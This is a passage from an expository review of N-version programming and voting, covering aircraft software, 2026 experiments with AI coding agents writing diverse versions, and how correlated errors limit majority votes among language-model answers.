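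Diminishing returns in testing give this argument some support. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures early, so each later correction improves the program less. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which a third of the faults found were so small that each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Extra testing of an already good program may improve it very little. They also describe an experiment in which professional programmers worked to commercial standards, and a second program in a recovery block masked about 70% of the failures of the first. If two versions cost twice as much as one, a cut of that size is a modest return on the extra money. The return may be better than it looks, since improving a single program by the same amount could cost more than writing a second, and a backup sometimes needs fewer functions than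 the main program.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini replied that Hatton's case depends on the gain from voting growing, or at least not shrinking, as the versions get better. The 1986 and NASA data do not show this, since Littlewood and colleagues found opposite trends in them. They conceded that neither experiment was designed to answer the question. They also mention a simulation in which the versions' failures became more dependent as testing improved them, and preliminary modelling of their own in which the dependence could rise or fall. They object to the claim that several versions are always more economical, but do not argue that one version is always better.

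Forecasts depend heavily on how the gain from pairing versions changes with their quality. Popov and colleagues show this with the mixed pairs from 1986, which failed 64 times less often than one version and 30 times more often than independence predicts. With versions 100 times more reliable, a pair would fail about once in 10 million uses if the first ratio stayed the same, or about once in a billion if the second did. Popov and colleagues see no theoretical reason to prefer either assumption. The plateau in the online-judge programs is closer to the first, although it comes from small programs and only from pairs.

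That plateau also allows a rough estimate for voting. A vote of three fails with probability 3E[θ²] − 2E[θ³], which is between one and three times E[θ²], the probability that both of two versions fail. A gain of 10 to 100 times for a pair therefore means a gain of between 3 and 100 times for a vote of three. To match the vote, spending the money for the other two versions on a single version would have to make it that much more reliable.

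Some engineers think a limited development budget is usually better spent on one version than on several. Lee Pike's 2009 post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* describes a 2001 article by Lui Sha that compares the two options and almost always favours one reliable implementation over three voted ones. Pike grants that voting improves reliability, but thinks it improves it too little to compete with other kinds of fault tolerance. (Popov and colleagues quote his post as an example of the belief that the 1986 experiment proved diversity useless, which is harsher than what he wrote.) Hatton and Sha disagree about how much a larger budget improves one program and how much voting among three programs improves reliability. Both amounts vary from project to project, and developers can't measure them before choosing.

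### Airbus and Boeing

The two largest aircraft makers also faced this choice and decided differently. Airbus put diverse software in the flight-control systems of its A320, A330 and A340 families and imposed differences on the teams that wrote it. According to Littlewood and colleagues, this diversity gave additional confidence in aircraft that depended on software more than any earlier airliner had. Airbus did not rely on it to certify the aircraft.

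The rules of the time gave Airbus little reason to ask for more. Civil aviation guidelines from 1992 let a manufacturer offer diversity in place of some standard assurance practices, but only if the manufacturer could demonstrate the specific benefit. Butler and Finelli's calculation shows that, with a target of about one failure in a billion hours, no feasible test could measure how often two versions fail together. It is therefore much easier for a manufacturer to use diverse software alongside the standard practices than in place of them.

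Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would restrict communication between software and system engineers. That communication is an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. Both companies did use different processors in the redundant channels, which protects against hardware design faults.

The European reactor project gives Boeing's argument some support, since the faults that remained after careful development came from the specification. An engineer who can ask what a requirement is for may notice such a mistake. In Salako and Strigini's terms, communication between teams may lower each version's failure rate but also raise the covariance between their failures. System reliability depends on both, so more communication can be the better choice even though it makes the versions more alike.

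The same reasoning suggests that a company need not choose between complete isolation and a single version. Salako and Strigini note that two versions whose teams talk to each other might be more reliable than either alternative. A project could, for example, send every team the same corrections to the specification and still give each its own tests. Salako and Strigini have no general rule for how much communication is best, because that depends on how many requirement errors it removes and how many shared misunderstandings it spreads, neither of which anyone has measured for an airliner.

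Service records do not settle the matter either, because a good single version could have produced the same record. In 2001, Littlewood and colleagues reviewed the field and found no reports of a catastrophic failure caused by a software design fault in the critical systems that used diverse versions. Versions had disagreed in service, but a disagreement can come from a passing hardware fault or from two correct programs that round differently, as well as from a mistake masked by the vote. The manufacturers said they had found some software faults, none of them threatening.

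Industrial standards now encourage the method but allow only modest credit for it. Van der Meulen reports that IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic control systems, recommends diverse programming at its three lower safety levels and highly recommends it at the top one. The car industry's ISO 26262 also highly recommends diverse design for its most critical class. Yet van der Meulen and Revilla note that under IEC 61508, redundancy lets a developer claim an improvement of only one safety level, a factor of 10. That is the bottom of the range they measured, and a tiny fraction of the improvement expected if versions of the quality the standard requires failed independently.

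## Programs written by AI coding agents

Much of the argument about N-version programming is about whether each extra version is worth the cost of another team. A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it create files, run programs and correct what it has written. Many agents can each write a version from the same specification for far less than it would cost to hire as many teams. Three studies from the summer of 2026 measured how often such versions fail together. In most of the comparisons, they failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

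### The 1986 experiment with agents as programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Javier Ron, Benoit Baudry and Martin Monperrus gave the original launch specification to five agent systems: Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. Across these systems, 23 models each attempted the program once in each of Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. As in 1986, the agents also received fifteen sample inputs with the correct outputs and the limited-precision comparison function, and each program had to pass 200 random cases. The researchers used a new reference program in Python, which they checked with 82 tests.

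Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed, 12 produced no usable program, 5 crashed and 4 gave a wrong answer. The agents had no chance to repair a rejected program, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a Shape of Code blog post comparing the two experiments.

On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. The worst of the other 21 failed 10,469 times. (Knight and Leveson's own table shows that 21 versions also failed in the 1986 experiment, though Ron, Baudry and Monperrus give the number as 24.) Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, while the 1986 formula for independent failures predicts 115. The difference is far too large to be due to chance (z = 29.2).

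The ratio of 429 to 115 is lower than the tenfold excess of 1986, but it understates how alike the programs were. Each input counts once, whether two programs fail on it or eighteen. Much of the expected 115 also comes from one very unreliable program. Without it, the formula would predict about 31 shared failures, and the observed number would still be 429. The excess is much larger within a single language. Two or more programs failed together on 419 inputs in each language, where independence predicts 24 for Python, 5 for Rust and 3 for Pascal.

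To see which programs failed alike, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus calculated a correlation, φ, for each pair. Let T be the number of inputs, F1 and F2 the numbers of failures of the two programs, and B the number of inputs on which both fail. Then

φ = (T × B − F1 × F2) / √(F1 × F2 × (T − F1) × (T − F2)).

φ is 1 if the two programs fail on exactly the same inputs, about 0 if their failures are independent, and negative if they fail together less often than that. It has no value for a program that never fails, which leaves 210 pairs. In 121 of these, φ was exactly 1. Of those 121 pairs, 81 combined two languages and 87 combined two agent systems, so neither kind of difference had kept the programs from failing identically.

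### The circle mistake

Most of the failures came from the ninth and fourteenth launch conditions. The ninth is met when at least one set of three radar points, spaced a given number of places apart in the list, is too spread out to fit inside a circle of a given radius. The fourteenth adds a test with another radius. To evaluate either condition correctly, a program needs the smallest circle that encloses the three points. Many of the agents' programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead.

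The smallest circle enclosing three points passes through all three unless they form a triangle with an angle wider than 90 degrees. In that case, its diameter is the triangle's longest side, and the third point lies inside it. The circle through all three points is then larger, sometimes much larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the radius limit is 6, the points fit, but a program that checks the circle through all three reports that they don't.

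Such triangles are common, yet the mistake caused wrong results on only 419 inputs in a million. The likely reason is the masking that Bishop found in the reactor programs. The ninth condition holds if any one set of three points is too spread out, so misjudging one set makes no difference if another set really is too spread out. This may also explain why the Rust programs never failed on the second condition, which applies the same test to consecutive points. A list of 100 points contains 98 consecutive sets of three, whereas the spacing in the ninth condition can leave only one set to check. The 200 acceptance cases would expose a fault this rare only about 8% of the time.

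The circle mistake does not fit the explanation in the paper's abstract, which traces many of the shared failures to places where the specification is hard or ambiguous. The ninth condition in Knight and Leveson's appendix concerns points that "cannot be contained within or on a circle" of the given radius, and nothing in it suggests that the circle must touch all three. Most of the programs that passed the acceptance test got it right from the same words. In the body of the paper, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus class the mistake as an implementation error. It resembles the forgotten 180-degree case of 1986, a geometric oversight that is easy to make with a familiar textbook formula.

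The specification is ambiguous in its third and tenth conditions, which compare an angle with limits slightly below and slightly above 180 degrees. The glossary allows programmers to measure the angle either clockwise or anticlockwise. Both directions give the same answer in exact arithmetic, but sometimes not with the limited-precision comparison function. Programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro measured the angle in the opposite direction from the reference program and disagreed with it in borderline cases. As in 1986, one can doubt whether such disagreements are failures, but they probably account for only 10 of the 429 shared cases.

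### What the vote removed

The average agent-written program failed on 387 of the million inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus formed all 17,296 possible groups of three and found that voting failed on 131 inputs for the average group and on none for 11,844 groups. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. They don't say which faults caused the voting failures, but readers can work this out from the published counts.

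Sixteen of the programs failed on exactly the same 419 inputs, and they account for 120 of the 121 pairs with φ = 1. The two programs in the other pair failed together on ten different inputs, which with the 419 make up the 429. Two more programs, one of them the worst, failed on the same 419 inputs and on others. So 18 of the 48 programs shared one fault, almost certainly the circle mistake.

A group of three loses the vote on those 419 inputs if it contains at least two of the 18. There are 153 ways to choose two of the 18, 30 programs without the fault to complete the group, and 816 ways to choose all three from the 18. The number of such groups is therefore

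153 × 30 + 816 = 5,406,

and their contribution to the average over all groups is

5,406 × 419 / 17,296 = 130.96.

The published average is 130.99, and the pair with ten shared failures accounts for the remaining 0.03. One shared fault caused nearly every failure that got past the vote.

The calculation also shows that most of the improvement came from outvoting the single worst program. Failures unique to that program account for about four-fifths of the drop from 387 failures, the average for one program, to 131 after voting. The circle mistake, which more than a third of the programs had made, caused about 157 of the 387, and voting reduced that to 131, a cut of one-sixth. Voting removed almost all of the other 230, because hardly any two programs shared them.

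The same method gives the result for larger votes, which the table compares with the 1986 programs.

| Programs voting | Failures per million, students in 1986 | Failures per million, agents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 702 | 387 |
| 3 | 37 | 131 |
| 5 | 9.6 | 111 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 81 |

A typical agent-written program failed about half as often as a typical student's, but a vote among three agent-written programs failed more than three times as often as a vote among three students' programs. The two experiments used different reference programs and may have drawn their random inputs differently, so their absolute failure rates are only roughly comparable. It is much harder to explain in this way why voting reduced failures less for the agents' programs. When one of the students' 1986 programs failed, another had a 1.8% chance of failing too, compared with about 15% for the agents' programs.

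In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the 419 inputs have a difficulty of about 18/48, or 0.375. Because this is below one half, a large enough group of programs would outvote the mistake, but that outcome is guaranteed only with at least 37 programs. In 1986, the corresponding group size was 17.

A single well-chosen program would have done better than most of these groups. All eleven admitted programs from OpenAI Codex handled the million inputs without a failure. But a buyer could not have known this before the test, and results on a single programming problem are a narrow basis for choosing a supplier.

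Each model wrote only one program per language, so the experiment can't show how much one model's attempts differ. The models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were current in the first half of 2026. Stronger models have come out since, and nobody seems to have published a rerun with them. They may well make the circle mistake less often, but the mistakes they still make could be just as widely shared.

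### Two hundred problems and twelve models

A single problem could be unusual, and Bishop suspected that the launch problem was close to a worst case. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Rodrigo Pato Nogueira and three colleagues started with 1,651 programming-contest problems. They dropped very short problems and those that nearly all or too few models could solve, which left 224. Twelve models each wrote five programs for every combination of problem, language and prompt style. There were five languages and three prompt styles: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution.

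The researchers discarded the 40.8% of programs that failed any of three basic tests. They ran the rest on ten ordinary tests per problem and about twenty edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. For each pair of programs they compared the number of shared failures, B, with the number expected if each program's failures fell on the tests at random:

Z = (B − E) / √V, where E = F1 × F2 / T and V = F1 × F2 × (T − F1) × (T − F2) / (T² × (T − 1)).

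If two programs each fail three of ten tests, E is 0.9 and √V is 0.7, so Z is 3 if they fail the same three. The average Z over all pairs was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. About two-thirds of the pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance.

Nogueira and colleagues conclude that failures become more alike on edge cases, but part of the rise in Z comes from its formula. Z equals φ multiplied by √(T − 1), so it grows with the number of tests, T, even when the overlap stays the same. With ten ordinary tests and about twenty edge cases, the two average Z values correspond to φ of roughly 0.68 and 0.77, which is a much smaller increase. The baseline also treats all tests as equally hard, so any difference in difficulty raises Z. This hardly matters to someone relying on a vote, because uneven difficulty is what makes separately written programs fail together.

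To measure how much the overlap reduces the benefit of voting, Nogueira and colleagues define redundancy effectiveness as the improvement of a vote over its average member, divided by the improvement it would achieve if the members failed independently. They count a problem as solved only if the program or the vote passes every test. By this measure, average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. Five independent programs would have gained about 0.07 instead of 0.03, so the effectiveness was 0.44.

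| How the voting programs were chosen | Effectiveness, three programs | Effectiveness, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| At least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| At least two languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| At least two styles | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Mixing models helped most, and all twelve models gained more from other models' programs than from their own. Mixing languages helped a little. Asking for an unconventional solution barely changed the code or which tests it failed. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, pairs of programs written under the same prompt scored only 0.02 to 0.03 higher than pairs written under different prompts.

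The results depended heavily on which models were mixed. The pair whose failures overlapped least, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached an effectiveness of 0.69 with five programs. For one pair of weak models, voting among five programs did worse than using a single program, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts when most versions fail on the hard inputs. Here too, no mixture beat the best single version. The most reliable pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, solved 97% of problems, while GPT-OSS alone solved 98%.

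The researchers also read about 650 partly correct programs for fifteen of the problems. In one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same mistake. The task was to work out how values on a grid were connected, and these programs used overall quantities such as the grid's dimensions and ignored where the values were. In another problem, many programs ran out of time on the same large inputs because they used a loop that takes longer as one of the input numbers grows, although a short calculation of fixed length gives the answer. Four of the models wrote 209 of the 254 programs that timed out in this way, and the strongest models wrote none.

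These models were not the best available even in the summer of 2026. The oldest, Claude 3 Haiku, dates from 2024, and the newest from late 2025. The stronger models in the study had less in common with the others, so newer ones might work better in combination. But programs by the same strong model still failed alike, especially on edge cases. The contest problems also have precise specifications and one right answer each, which Nogueira and colleagues consider the most favourable setting for independence.

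### Pairing a person's program with a model's

If models resemble each other more than they resemble people, a program written by a person may be the best partner for one written by a model. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) tested this on three problems from the online-judge archive that van der Meulen and Revilla had used: 3n+1, Factovisors, and "Factors and Factorials", which asks how often each prime number divides a factorial. Fourteen models wrote 24,800 programs for each problem, in four languages. The human programs dated from before language models were in common use.

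The researchers considered 1-out-of-2 systems and removed the worst programs step by step, as van der Meulen and Revilla had done. The gain is the average failure rate of single programs divided by the average failure rate of pairs.

| Problem and failure rate of one program | Two human programs | Two AI programs | One of each | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1, 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
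| Factovisors, 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

Mixed pairs did best in almost all of the comparisons, and in parts of the 3n+1 data they failed together less often than independence predicts. Littlewood and Miller had shown that this was possible for methods with different hard inputs. Here, 3,725 of the 5,000 test inputs for 3n+1 were hard for human programmers, whose programs failed on them about 43% of the time. Exactly 3,725 test inputs have a first number larger than the second, so the likely mistake was to assume that the range always starts at its smaller end. The commercial models failed on those inputs only about 2.5% of the time, but the same inputs were hard for the smaller models that anyone can download.

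In "Factors and Factorials" the result was reversed. Models of both kinds failed often on nearly every input. Almeida and colleagues attribute these failures to requirements such as the exact layout of the output, which gave people far less trouble. All three problems and discussions of their traps have been online for many years, so the models may have learned some of the answers from their training text, which they could not do for a new specification.

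The very large gains depend more on how rare faulty programs are than on how much their faults differ. In the 3n+1 data, pairs of AI programs reached a gain of about 11,500 when single programs failed on average once in ten million inputs. Every faulty program fails on at least one of the 5,000 test inputs, so in a pool that reliable, at most one program in 2,000 can be faulty. Two programs from the pool would hardly ever both be faulty, and the gain would be at least 2,000 even if every faulty program contained the same mistake. The human programs had a gain of about 1,900, which is roughly that minimum.

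Pairing a program with an unreliable one can also inflate the ratio. Suppose a program that fails on 1% of inputs is paired with one that always fails. The average single failure rate is 50.5% and the pair's is 1%, a gain of about 50, although the second program contributes nothing. Almeida and colleagues warn of a similar distortion in their own results. Pairing human programs with programs by the smaller models on 3n+1 gave a gain of over 2.9 million, but they credit nearly all the reliability of those pairs to the human program.

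They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. At higher temperatures, the models' programs failed somewhat more independently of each other on two of the three problems, but many more programs were unusable. For Factovisors, the number of usable programs fell from 3,723 at the lowest setting to 1,964 at the highest. The gain from pairing a model's program with a person's stayed the same at every temperature. Raising the temperature apparently makes a model's mistakes more varied without changing how similar they are to people's mistakes.

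### Versions that inherit one source

Some projects use AI-written versions for narrower purposes, where a shared misunderstanding matters less. *Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to rewrite existing functions and kept only the variants that a verification tool had proved equivalent to the original. It produced 234 such variants from 30 functions. Running several variants of a function side by side protects against a compiler translating one of them wrongly, because compiler bugs often depend on exactly how the code is written. It doesn't protect against mistakes in the original function, because every variant reproduces them by design.

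Other projects start from a shared specification. *Jas* (Hickey, 2026) describes building a vector illustration program five times, for Rust, Swift, OCaml, Python and web browsers, in about 120 evening hours of work with AI. All five versions follow one detailed, executable specification. On a mailing list for safety engineers, one member remarked that the question of correctness had moved from the code to the specification. In *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, Thomas (2026) replied that Hickey does not claim high dependability. He compared the models to people who were taught much the same things and so make the same oversights, and he hoped for more research before anyone called the method adequate for safety applications.

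When an AI coding agent misreads a specification, its tests can contain the same mistake as its program. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes an agent that writes both from the same misunderstanding, so the program passes the tests although both are wrong. Having a second agent write the tests helps only if it does not pick up the misreading from the first agent's code, explanations or tests. Even then, two agents running on the same model may misread the specification alike, and it is an open question whether separating them is enough or the second agent needs a different model. Same-model voting had low effectiveness in Nogueira and colleagues' data, which favours a different model, although those votes were among programs and did not involve one agent testing another's program. A different model is no guarantee either, since programs by models from several companies contained the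 circle mistake.

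## Voting among answers from language models

People also put questions directly to language models and take the majority answer from several calls. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced this method, called self-consistency, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*.

The model writes out its reasoning before each answer, and the reasoning differs from call to call, but the vote counts only the final answers. Wang and colleagues expected different lines of correct reasoning to lead to the same answer, and mistaken reasoning to lead to a variety of wrong answers. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Google's PaLM 540B model got 56.5% right when it always chose the most likely next word. With a vote among forty sampled answers, it got 74.4% right.

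Later models make fewer errors, so voting has fewer to correct. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that the gains from voting level off early and sometimes turn into losses. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared voting among eight calls with a single call on 500 mathematics problems. Models that reason at length before answering started at about 95% and gained 1.1 percentage points, while models that don't started at 84% to 90% and gained 3.5. Voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups, so the gain was smaller for the models that started with fewer errors.

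### Independent calls that still fail together

Repeated calls to one model with the same prompt meet Eckhardt and Lee's assumption that teams do not influence each other, a condition that real projects rarely meet. Each call makes its own random choices, and nothing that one call writes reaches another. For a fixed question, the calls are independent draws from a single distribution of answers, and θ(x) is the chance that one call gets question x wrong. Calls therefore fail together more often than independence predicts only because θ differs between questions. (If the user turns the randomness off, the calls become copies, and voting among them is useless.)

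Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested this in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 downloadable models to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate. They measured errors in powers of ten and split each into the model's average error on that question and the answer's deviation from that average. Within a run, the deviations of two answers to the same question were practically uncorrelated (correlations between −0.01 and 0.03), as the assumption requires. But in the median model, 90.6% of the variance in error came from differences in average error between questions.

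Averaging several answers can cancel only the part that varies from call to call. Thirty calls reduced the error of a single answer by 1.7% in the median model and by 5.4% at best. If the answers to each question had scattered evenly around the truth, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. Fortuna and Bertalanič also express this as a number of independent answers. If two answers have correlation ρ across questions, N answers are worth

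N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.906, thirty calls are worth 1.1. These are weak models by current standards, and a single call came within a factor of about three of the truth on only 12% to 34% of the questions.

The calls are independent in this sense only if the prompt stays the same. Some of Fortuna and Bertalanič's runs used different versions of the prompt, and one model's answers within a team then appeared correlated by up to 0.65. The correlation disappeared when they compared each answer with the average for its own run. The prompt version was a common influence of the kind Salako and Strigini describe. Similarly, Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that one model's errors on different questions became related when a whole pass shared a random seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices.

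### Three questions

Suppose a model answers three yes-or-no questions. A single call is wrong 2% of the time on question A, 30% on B and 60% on C. The table gives the chance that a vote is wrong.

| Calls | 1 | 3 | 9 | 25 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 2% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0% |
| Question B | 30% | 21.6% | 9.9% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Question C | 60% | 64.8% | 73.3% | 84.6% | 100% |
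| Average of the three | 30.7% | 28.8% | 27.7% | 28.8% | 33.3% |
| Prediction if calls failed independently | 30.7% | 22.4% | 10.7% | 2.1% | 0% |

As with programs, voting helps where a single answer is usually right (A and B) and hurts where it is usually wrong (C). The average error rate is lowest at about nine calls, where the vote is still wrong 27.7% of the time, compared with 10.7% if the calls failed independently. When one call is wrong, the chance that a second is also wrong rises from 31% to 49%.

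The user can't see any of this in the votes. With 25 calls, B typically splits about 17 to 8 in favour of the right answer, and C splits 15 to 10 in favour of the wrong one. A thousand calls would split C about 600 to 400, which is too lopsided to be chance. That would show that the model leans towards this answer, but the answer could still be wrong.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports this pattern in yes-or-no decisions by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B about whether coding work met a list of requirements. On about a fifth of the decisions, a single call was right less than half the time. Accuracy on these decisions fell from 10.5% with one vote to 4.4% with five and zero with nine. The zero was guaranteed because the same nine answers were used to select this group, but the earlier decline is informative and explains why the model's overall score rose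 at first and then fell as votes were added.

### When there are more than two answers

If a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that, as the number of calls grows, a vote between the right answer and a wrong one almost always goes to whichever a single call is more likely to give. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time. A large vote is almost always right if the model's mistakes are spread over twenty wrong answers at 3% each, but almost always wrong if one wrong answer gets 45%.

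In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 answers from each of two small models to every question in GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test of 198 questions with four options each. Voting made the right answer less likely on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% and from 27.3% to 31.3%, because it fell a little on many questions and rose a lot on a few. Strong agreement was a poor guide to correctness. On the questions where the calls agreed most, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for the first model and only 28.6% for the second, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

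Better models get fewer such questions wrong, but their remaining wrong answers may be more alike. Althoubi tested this with two Qwen3 models whose long reasoning can be switched on and off without changing anything else about the model, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question were identical. Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons (two sizes of model on five tests). For the smaller model on the 500 mathematics problems, for example, the rate rose from 38% to 51%. Over the same tests, the share of questions that a model got wrong more than half the time fell from 37% to 14%. With reasoning on, voting can therefore fail on fewer questions, but the wrong answers to those questions are harder to outvote.

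### How often different models give the same wrong answer

Using several models should help if the models get different questions wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how far this is true, using published answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards. One covers 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other 71 models and 14,042 questions. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

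| | 349 models | 71 models |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if wrong options were picked at random | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs above the random figure | 100% | 97.5% |

The random figure is a low baseline because wrong options are rarely equally tempting, and two unrelated models, or two students, may choose the same one. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter baseline with 38 models on ten tests. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how strongly each question draws wrong answers towards one option. They then scored the pair's overlap on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the largest possible excess. Pairs whose free-form writing was most alike scored 0.167. Pairs whose writing differed most scored 0.086, about half as much but still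 above chance. This baseline accounts for tempting options but not for some questions being harder than others, so part of the excess comes from the uneven difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described.

Both this question of chance and the question of capability matter to Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), who propose a measure of similarity in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. It compares the agreement between two models with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

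κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they are independent, both are right on 64% of the questions and both pick the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or 1.3%, so they should agree on 65.3% of the questions. If they agree on 76% instead, κ is 0.31. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, not only its first choice.

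Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same with a different measure. According to their regression, two models that are both one standard deviation above average in accuracy give the same wrong answer more often than two models of average accuracy, by about 5 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and about 13 on the smaller one.

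Later studies of stronger models also found correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models as judges that choose the better of two responses. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, almost as high as the 0.40 between models from Google's Gemini family. Between a leading model and a weaker downloadable one, the correlation was 0.07. The experiment does not identify the cause. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges was equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The errors of human forecasters typically correlate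 at 0.1 to 0.3.

### What voting across models gains

At least one model in a group is right more often than the best single model, but a vote captures little of the difference. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and at least one was right on 98.4% of the questions. The best single model scored 90.5% and a majority vote 84.3%. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) put 3,076 medical questions to twelve models. The vote scored 88.0% and the best model 88.3%. Even the best committee, four models chosen after seeing the results, scored only 89.4%, at three times the cost of the best model.

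A vote among different models can be less accurate than the best of them, partly because weak models can outvote a strong one. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared the vote of every group of three from 15 models, 455 groups in all, with the group's best member. The vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate on a hard test and 2 points less accurate on an easier mix. When the voters instead came from six models of similar accuracy, a vote of three beat three answers from the best one by 2.7 points on average. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for repeated answers from one model. Fortuna and Bertalanič similarly found that, on Fermi questions, mixing five similar models reduced the error by 6.6% relative to teams built from one of them, but no mixture was significantly better than a team built from the best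 model.

A vote can't produce the right answer to a question that every model gets wrong. Chen collected answers from 67 models, including the leading ones of mid-2026, and all of them were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, so no method that chooses among their answers can score above 94.8%. This limit can't be worked out from a single correlation figure, as Eckhardt and Lee had objected in the case of programs, because groups of models with the same accuracies and the same pairwise correlations can differ in how often all of them fail. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all the models would fail on 2.1% of the problems.

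The limit also depends on the question format. For each question in Chen's multiple-choice sample from GPQA Diamond, at least one model answered correctly. When Chen removed the options and asked 79 of the questions again, all the models failed on the same 10. With four options and dozens of models, at least one model will probably pick the right letter by luck.

*Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen, 2025) measures what can be lost by choosing answers by consensus. Ten small coding models each wrote ten candidate solutions to every problem in three sets. A selection rule then picked ten of the hundred candidates for each problem, and the problem counted as solved if at least one of the ten passed its tests. The consensus rule picked the candidates whose text was most similar to all the others. Another rule picked candidates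 that were as different from each other as possible.

| Problems solved | Repairing short Java functions (164) | Repairing real Java projects (525) | Programming contests (454) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 122 | 112 | 155 |
| Ten most similar candidates | 69 | 22–25 | 103–104 |
| One candidate from each model | 123 | 97 | 169 |
| Ten most varied candidates | 127–133 | 152–167 | 158–170 |
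| Solved by any candidate | 141 | 205 | 185 |

On the real Java projects, the ten models together could repair 83% more bugs than the best one alone. Choosing by consensus turned that gain into a loss of about four-fifths. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues call this the popularity trap, because models often produce similar wrong code, which consensus then selects over a correct solution that only one or two models found. The rule does worse than an ordinary vote would, because the ten most similar candidates are likely to be near copies, so the tests try one idea ten times. Selecting varied candidates also requires tests that can identify a right answer, so it can't be used to pick a single answer when there is no way to check it.

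Two papers are more favorable to voting across models. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that agreement among independently trained models can select answers better than a model trained to grade each step of a solution, and that the decisive condition is low correlation between the models' errors. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) finds that a second model can improve on a weaker model's vote by overriding it, but does not show that this works better than using the more accurate model alone.

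### Why models make the same mistakes

The most common explanation for these shared errors is that developers train their models on much the same text. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked models from four families the same questions about 300 writing systems, and their answers erred in the same directions and by similar amounts. Shared text is a natural explanation because the families have almost nothing in common except that they learned from the same web. It remains an inference, since nobody in that study trained a model on different text to see whether the errors changed. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same architecture, gave the same wrong answer up to 8 percentage points more often, but models that shared neither still had large overlaps in their errors. Goel and colleagues note that even a quite different architecture may not make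 models' mistakes much more varied.

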